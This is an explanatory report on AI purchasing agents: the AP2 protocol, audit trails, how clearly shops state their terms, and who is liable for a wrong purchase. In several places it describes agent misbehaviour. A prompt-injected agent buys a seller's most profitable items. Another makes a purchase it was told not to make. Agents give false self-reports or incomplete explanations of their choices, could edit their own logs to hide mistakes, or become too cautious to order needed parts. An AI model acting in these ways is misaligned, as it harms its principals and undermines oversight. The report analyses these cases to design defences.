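AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over a language model, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Somebody who steals the sneaker mandates can't use them without the agent's secret key, and can't attach the payment to a different basket.

A hijacked agent can still make bad choices within its authority. The protocol relies on the mandate's conditions to limit how bad those choices can be. This works well when the mandate covers one shoe at one shop. But if it lists forty acceptable groceries and allows $200 a week, a seller who controls the agent can have it buy $200 of the most profitable ones every week, and every signature will be valid.

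Protection against paying twice is weaker than it should be, because it relies on the agent's software not to sign a second order while the first may still go through. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. If the agent's software fails and nobody else checks, one $199 purchase can become two. Reserving the money at the wallet would prevent this, so a principal should check whether the wallet does it.

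This list of threats comes from the protocol's own designers, who know it well but have less reason than an outsider to look for its flaws.

### Verifiable Intent and the standards bodies

Mastercard introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record, according to *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). Google helped develop the system, which works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

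AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, says AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate a user's permission, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent and verify it as evidence. A card issuer could then use the same method to check what a user had approved, whichever protocol the shop used.

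Google and Mastercard have given both systems to the FIDO Alliance, which announced the work on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. The group will evaluate both systems and develop them further, according to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so the details of AP2 may still change.

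AP2 describes how to use mandates and receipts in a dispute, but not how long companies must keep them or how anyone retrieves them. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for feedback on a draft framework for agent payments that may help fill this gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework proposes services that would let payment companies register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a purchase.

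In September 2026, Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, still described who is behind an agent's purchase, and how anyone could confirm it, as a basic unresolved question (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

### What a sufficient audit trail holds

Several accurate records can still fail to explain a purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task.

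Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number, which every company involved would store with its own records. The agent's provider would also keep the user's original words alongside the limits it derived from them. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

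An auditor who wants to know whether a purchase was sensible, as well as permitted, needs more than AP2 keeps. For a factory's bearing order, a sufficient record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Who should write it | In AP2's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in force | Up to $1,000 per order from two suppliers | Approval software | Yes |
| Forecast | 27% chance that pump 14 fails this month | Forecasting software | No |
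| Evidence seen | Vibration readings, stock count and supplier's page | The systems that supplied them | Only the final basket |
| Alternatives rejected | A $740 bearing with slow delivery, asking, or waiting | Software that logs each page and offer the agent opens | No |
| Model version and instructions | The exact release and text in use that day | The platform that runs the model | No |
| Limits checked | $4,000 left of the monthly cap before the order | Payment software | Partly |
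| Payment | $900 to the first supplier at 09:20 | Payment processor | Yes |
| Delivery | One bearing, part number checked | Warehouse | No |
| Whether the need was real | The old bearing was badly worn | The fitter | No |

AP2's entry for limits is only partial because the receipt doesn't include the running total. An auditor can compare the $900 with the maximum per order, but has to collect every earlier payment under the same mandate to check the total budget.

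The software should log the forecast before the agent orders, because after a pump has failed, people can easily believe that the failure was obvious. With a year of logged forecasts, including those that didn't lead to an order, the factory can check how well calibrated they were.

An audit trail should show how old each piece of evidence was when the agent used it. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact with its source, retrieval time, expiry date and confidence level. If an agent bought a second bearing on Monday because it relied on Friday's stock count, an auditor could see the reason at once. The system adds later events, such as a refund, as linked records and leaves the original unchanged. The paper is a company's description of its own design and doesn't test how well it works, but both the dated facts and the linked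 records are easy to copy.

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because it may take weeks to learn whether the need was real. The fitter should enter the result under the same reference number as the forecast. Otherwise the factory will have no reliable way to match inspection reports to orders.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of a mistake, by accident or because somebody has hijacked it. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. The hashes don't prove that an entry was true when it was written, and they don't reveal purchases that nobody logged. Comparing the log with the card statement will find most of the unlogged purchases.

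de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, apply a ranking of evidence to online purchases. Simplified, it looks like this:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The agent's own record | That the agent reported seeing certain terms |
| An offer signed by the shop | That the shop committed to those terms |
| A copy of the page captured by an independent witness | That the shop displayed those terms at that time |
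| The payment processor's record | The amount, the payee, the time and the payment's status |
| A carrier's scan | That a delivery took place, and when |

The agent's own record ranks lowest. The false reports from Operator and from Andon Labs' agents show why.

An agent's explanation of its reasons is even weaker evidence. When somebody asks a language model why it chose a supplier, it generates a new answer from the text in its context. That text may no longer include the pages it read when it made the choice, and the provider may have replaced the model since. The answer may also leave out real influences, such as a product's position on the page, and mention price or delivery instead.

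An explanation logged before the purchase is better than one written afterward, because the agent can't fit it to the outcome, but it still may not give the real reason. A company with a complete log can test the explanation by rerunning the decision with one fact changed. If the agent says it chose a supplier for fast delivery but picks the same supplier when the delivery times are swapped, speed probably wasn't the reason. The test needs the original model version and the pages the agent saw, and it takes several runs because a model's choices vary.

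### A test of what shops let anyone prove

*Get In, Decide, Prove* comes from Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto. It tests different shops with the same kind of task, whereas most tests keep the shop the same and vary the agent. It checks whether an agent can reach the offer, whether the published terms are clear enough to decide on a purchase, and whether anyone could later prove what the agent had agreed to.

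In September 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed four large companies in detail. They wrote one purchase request for each, with seven criteria such as the total price and the refund terms. Three of the companies blocked access to their offer pages for software that openly identified itself as automated. An AI assistant could read the offer pages of all three through an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step.

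| Company | Criteria the pages settled, out of seven | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | Whether a cancelled booking gets a full refund |
| Resort | 6 | The total price including tax |
| Hotel | 5 | The total price and the cancellation terms |
| Subscription service with hardware | 3 | The total price and the refund terms, among others |

The agent couldn't confirm that any of the four offers met its request. It could rule out the resort's offer, because the cancellation terms were clear and didn't meet the request. The airline had two policy pages with conflicting refund terms.

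None of the four sites provided a signed offer before purchase, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms it could establish. If the agent had booked and the airline had then changed its refund page, the customer would have had little proof of the original terms. But the assessment stopped before checkout, and a completed purchase might have produced better evidence, such as a confirmation email.

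Two larger checks suggest these problems are common but uneven. In a test of 555 merchants' sites, neither of the two automated visitors could read the home page at 105 (18.9%). The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites and 8% among sports and venue sites. In a separate sample of 330 online shops, rule-based software could determine whether the full price was clear at 196, and it was clear at only 18 of those. Missing tax information was the main reason.

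The figure of 18 is probably too low. When an AI model rechecked 192 of the software's judgements about prices and terms, it agreed with only 62%, and most of the errors were terms marked as missing that the page stated. Repeating the assessment a day later changed only 1.5% of the results, so the software was consistent even where it was wrong. A single AI assistant made the judgements in the four detailed assessments, and it had also helped write the rules. The study doesn't show that unclear terms lead to more disputes.

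AP2 could fix part of this, because the shop has to sign the basket before the agent commits. The record of the total would then come from the shop instead of the agent. The signed basket would establish the refund terms only if it included them, and AP2 leaves its contents to other standards. Few shops may be ready for AP2. Of the 429 sites researchers could check, 28 (6.5%) had published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard that AP2 works with.

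Until more shops sign their offers, a principal can have separate software save a copy of the offer and the refund page just before each large purchase. A shop could still dispute these copies because they come from the principal, but they are much better evidence than the agent's later account.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

A complete audit trail also contains detailed private information. A household's log could reveal medicines, diets and the weeks when nobody is home, and a competitor could learn from a company's log which machines are about to fail.

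AP2 limits this by splitting the information. The shop sees the items without needing the payment mandate, and the wallet receives the amount and payee without needing the basket. The agent also reveals only the relevant parts of each mandate, so if the user listed five acceptable shops, the chosen one sees only its own name. The approval software can add decoys so that the shop can't count the hidden alternatives.

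Hiding the payment mandate from the shop also protects the user's money. A shop that knows the agent can pay $200 has little reason to offer the sneakers for $150. But AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and the processor checks the payment mandates, so a large retailer could learn the maximum anyway. A user worried about this can set the maximum close to the normal price.

The split slows disputes because somebody has to collect the checkout records from the shop or the agent's provider, and the payment records from the wallet or the processor, then match them by their hashes. If either side has deleted its half, the proof is incomplete. The principal should keep its own copies of both, which take little space.

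Saved web pages take up more space than other records, but storage is rarely the main cost of an audit trail. If an agent saves 50 pages of 2 megabytes each for every order, 10,000 orders fill one terabyte, which a company can store cheaply. Protecting the data and paying people to read it cost more.

Some records also need to be kept longer than others. A household could delete the saved pages once the deadline for returns and disputes has passed, and keep the mandates and receipts for longer. A factory has to keep its forecasts at least until it knows whether the parts were needed, which may take a year or more. Keeping only the hash of a deleted page saves space and protects privacy, but the page can't be recovered from the hash, which is useful only if somebody else still has a copy to compare with it.

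### What signatures can't show

Suppose a user asks for shoes to run a marathon in, and the agent drafts a mandate for a pair of gold sneakers. The user glances at the screen and approves. The agent buys those sneakers for $199, the shop delivers them, and every signature is valid. The records prove that somebody approved the mandate and that the purchase matched it, but not that the agent understood the request.

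AP2 presents signed proof of intent as an answer to agents that misread or invent things. It works well against errors made after the user signs, such as an agent putting the wrong size in the basket. It does much less about earlier errors, because the agent itself turns the request into the conditions the user signs. The protocol requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of the request, but the experiments with planted errors and simulated assistants found that many people approve requests they would have refused on a closer look. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the user would have noticed a mistake.

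Keeping the user's original request would let an auditor compare it with the agent's version. The standard mandates have no field for the request, which protects privacy, but the agent's provider could store it separately and put its hash in the mandate. The user could then reveal the request in a dispute, and the hash would show whether it had been changed.

That still wouldn't settle whether the agent chose well among the purchases the mandate allowed. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, payment protocols sign the transaction and not the decision behind it. An agent with a valid coffee mandate can order every month while unopened bags pile up in the cupboard. The wallet will approve each order because it has no data on how much coffee is left. To find the unneeded orders, somebody has to compare the coffee in the cupboard with the agent's forecasts.

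## The law on who pays for an agent's wrong purchase

A complete audit trail can show how a mistake happened without settling who has to pay for it. In Wagman's holiday example, a family gives an agent a $5,000 budget and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. If the flights cost $2,000 and the family had clearly named the right weekend, current law would probably still leave the family with the loss unless somebody noticed the mistake within a day.

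### Why the booking probably stands

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Act calls such a program an electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule that applies only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

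The official comments on the 1999 Act treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters thought programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules if that happened.

The Act lets someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's software get out of the deal if the software offered no chance to correct the mistake, and if the person reports it promptly and hasn't benefited. In the holiday example, the family's own software made the mistake, so this rule probably doesn't help them.

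The general law on mistakes is not much better for the family. If only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer usually has to show that the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. Airlines sell seats for every weekend, so they have no reason to suspect that a buyer has chosen the wrong one. Courts can be strict even about extreme errors. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software and found no intention to exploit a mistake.

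The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change that. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Countries can add an exception that stops the seller from relying on the agent's action if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. The airline would still win here, but the family would have a much better case if the agent had told the airline that they needed to travel on 12 June and then accepted seats for 19 June. It therefore makes sense for the agent to tell the seller the dates.

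*Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This argument might help a household that told its agent only to "keep me stocked", but not a family whose agent bought the flights they asked for.

The family has a stronger claim over the checked bags, which the airline's agent dropped from a counteroffer without saying so. If that agent misled the family's agent, the airline may be liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

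### Refunds from the bank or card company

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards the limit starts at $50 and rises if the customer is slow to report a loss. Neither limit helps much if the cardholder authorised the agent. The credit card rule covers only use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, and only if the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

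Under the official commentary on the debit card rules, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for what that person spends, even if it is more than the customer allowed. The customer remains liable for new payments until they tell the bank that this person's payments are no longer authorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says banks treat AI agents in much the same way. A customer who withdraws an agent's authority should therefore tell the bank as well as change the setting in the app.

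The same reasoning could cover a purchase the customer never asked for. With Fowler's eggs, a bank could argue that logging Operator in to an account with a saved card gave the agent apparent authority. But the rules refer to a "person" who makes the payment, and nobody knows how courts will apply that word to software run by another company. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, says it is uncertain how existing payment protections apply to agents. Financial services lawyers expect lawsuits to test the question, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

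Other refund rules apply only if the seller did something wrong. US credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or didn't match the agreement. In the UK, the card company shares liability for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on credit card purchases above £100 and up to £30,000. Flights booked for the wrong weekend wouldn't qualify, because the airline kept its side of the agreement.

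EU and UK law also lets customers reclaim some payments they did authorise. This right applies when a seller collects a payment, such as by card, and the customer agreed to pay without fixing the exact amount. If the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected, given past spending and other circumstances, the customer has eight weeks to claim it back. A household whose agent spends £900 on coffee might have a claim, although a bank could reply that the agent had approved the exact total. The family's flights were within the budget, so the amount was not unexpected.

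### Cancelling the order

Cancellation rights depend heavily on what the agent bought and where:

| Purchase | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | A 24-hour hold or free cancellation, if booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure | No general right |
| Hotel room for fixed dates | Hotel's terms | No general right |
| Coffee, clothes or headphones bought online for a household | Shop's terms | 14 days from delivery, with exceptions such as perishable goods |
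| Bearing bought for a factory | Supplier's terms | Supplier's terms |

The US rule on flights lets the airline choose whether to offer the hold or free cancellation. With free cancellation, the family can recover the whole $2,000 if they read an alert and cancel the same evening, but a weekly summary would arrive too late.

In the EU and UK, a shop generally can't remove the 14-day right to cancel by calling an online sale final. The shopping agents that readily bought final-sale clothes in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment would therefore do less damage there than in the US. For hotel rooms, the law in all three places leaves the buyer dependent on the hotel's terms.

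### What banks and card companies have done

*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that several US banks have told customers they may have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Wells Fargo is one of them, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Under US law, a bank's terms can't take away a debit card customer's statutory rights, so the terms matter most where the statute is unclear. For now, that includes much of what agents do.

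California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Kiplinger reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The protection began in April 2026 and covers only agents registered with the company, according to State of AI. Visa and Mastercard have systems for issuing payment tokens to agents, but a token mainly shows which agent is paying. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, emphasises identifying the agent, who authorised it and what it may buy, and giving people a chance to refuse. These measures don't determine who pays if a wrong purchase goes through.

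On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Their report, described in The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), found that customers worried an agent might buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and were unsure whom to ask for help. The banks also warned that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

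The banks want sellers and payment firms to know when an agent is involved, and they want more openness about how agents decide. Both changes would help investigators, but neither would establish who pays for a wrong purchase. The banks have a clear interest in that question, since a rule that made them refund every regretted purchase could be expensive.

### Senator Warner's bill

The main US proposal for consumer agents is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It has not become law, and it will need to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

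Much of the bill is about competition. Large platforms would have to let users' chosen agents act for them, on fair terms and through a separate interface. In return, agents would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users couldn't waive these duties, according to an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

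Booking the wrong weekend looks like a breach of the duty to follow instructions, but the family might still get nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent binds its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers.

Senator Mark Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows how limited a provider's responsibility could be. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to keep its agents within their duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could hold it responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine. A provider would then have good reason to fix an error that affects thousands of families, but much less reason to refund any one family.

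The draft also defines the agents it covers as those that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers a month, so an agent that books directly with a small hotel may not be covered.

### Regulators and the EU AI Act

US banking regulators have mostly avoided the subject. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on how agents can prove their identity and authority, but Luitel notes that its proposed first project covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

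The EU AI Act has detailed rules on automatic logs and human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Booking holidays, reordering coffee and ordinary factory purchasing aren't on the list, but an agent that also assessed people's creditworthiness could be high-risk.

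The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It doesn't cover the cost of the flights either, because it applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, but not to purely financial losses.

A consumer may have an ordinary contract claim against the agent's provider. In the UK, anyone who supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty. The supplier may, however, be able to cap compensation at the price of the service. If the family pays £20 a month for the agent, the capped compensation would cover very little of the loss. US software terms often contain similar caps.

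### Who should bear the loss

The case for leaving the loss with the principal is that the principal chose to delegate, wrote the instructions and gets the benefit. If somebody else always paid, people would have less reason to give clear instructions or check their alerts. Some would also claim that the agent had misunderstood when they had changed their minds. But a family can't inspect or repair the model, so making the family pay does little to prevent the next mistake.

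The agent's provider can fix the model and spot an error that appears once in each of a thousand households. Judging by its headings, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, another US proposal, would make AI developers and deployers liable for harm and restrict contract terms that unfairly limit that liability. But a provider facing open-ended claims may offer fewer services or charge careful users more to cover careless ones.

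Merchants control how clearly their pages state dates and terms, and an airline can often resell a seat if it learns of the mistake early. These are good reasons to allow a short cancellation period on all agent purchases, but they do little to justify making an honest airline pay months later, after the flight has left with the seat empty.

Payment firms can spread losses over millions of customers, as they already do with card fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 law limiting liability for unauthorised electronic payments with giving people the confidence to adopt them. But a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised, a problem discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Without that information, the bank can't prevent errors such as a booking for the wrong weekend.

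Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a family's agent gets the date wrong on one nonrefundable booking in 200, and each mistake costs $2,000, for an average loss of $10 per booking. For a few cents, the provider could have ordinary software compare the ticket with the request. If this caught nine mistakes in ten, refunding the rest would cost the provider an average of $1 per booking. The family could also check every ticket, but would then lose much of the benefit of letting the agent buy without approval.

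The answer changes with the cause of the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply | What would show this |
|---|---|---|
| The family named the wrong weekend | The family | The original request |
| The agent misread the request | The agent's provider | The original request and the booking |
| The airline misstated its terms | The airline | A signed offer or saved page |
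| The payment exceeded a signed limit | The wallet or card company | The mandate and payment record |

Investigating every case this way could cost more than the flights, so the rule needs simple tests. Wagman's example of a successful rule comes from the card industry's switch to chips, when certain fraud losses moved to whichever party hadn't adopted the technology. The rule worked partly because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader. For agents, comparable tests would be whether the provider asked before making a nonrefundable purchase, or whether the wallet enforced the limit.

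The best of these options seems to be making the provider pay for misread instructions unless the original request shows that the user was at fault. The user could still pay the first $50, as with a stolen credit card, to discourage careless instructions. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment standards will settle this, because each would prefer that another company bear the loss.

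### How liability changes limits and records

Until the rules change, a principal should assume that they will bear the loss. Kiplinger relays advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance. This limits the loss even if the agent's software fails to enforce its spending limits, provided the bank blocks overdrafts and doesn't top up the account from savings.

If providers had to pay, they would probably lower limits and ask more questions, especially before final sales. They could also make agents too cautious. If the pump agent's provider had to pay $150 for every unneeded bearing but nothing when a pump stopped without a spare, it would save the most by never ordering. That would cost the factory $12,000 a month in the earlier example. A contract for such an agent should also make the provider pay something when the agent fails to order a needed part.

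If providers have to refund purchases when an agent misreads a request, they also have a reason to lose the record of that request. The law could deal with this by presuming the user is right whenever the provider can't produce the record. Warner's draft would let users demand the agent's records, except those they had told it to delete, so a user who routinely clears the history could destroy their own evidence.

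### Loyalty when merchants pay

A human agent who buys for somebody else normally owes them loyalty and can't secretly take a commission from the seller. Software isn't a legal person, and the company that supplies it doesn't automatically become the user's legal agent. A US provider that earns money from merchants may therefore owe its users little beyond what its contract and the general ban on deceptive practices require. According to Wagman, OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but this could change.

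Warner's draft would forbid an agent from acting in a way that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Suppose two equally good hotels cost $180 and $200, and the more expensive one pays the agent's provider a $20 commission. Choosing it would cost the user an extra $20, so it would probably break the rule. If both hotels cost $180, taking the commission might be allowed. The wording leaves a gap, though, because the draft defines the agent as the software, while the provider receives the commission. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as effectively binding providers too, but naming providers in the draft would be safer.

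Disclosing commissions, the usual remedy in advertising, works poorly for unattended purchases because nobody is there to read the notice. The user could instead forbid the agent to consider paid offers, or require it to log every commission next to the options it rejected. An auditor could then check whether the agent picks the same hotels when the commissions are removed.
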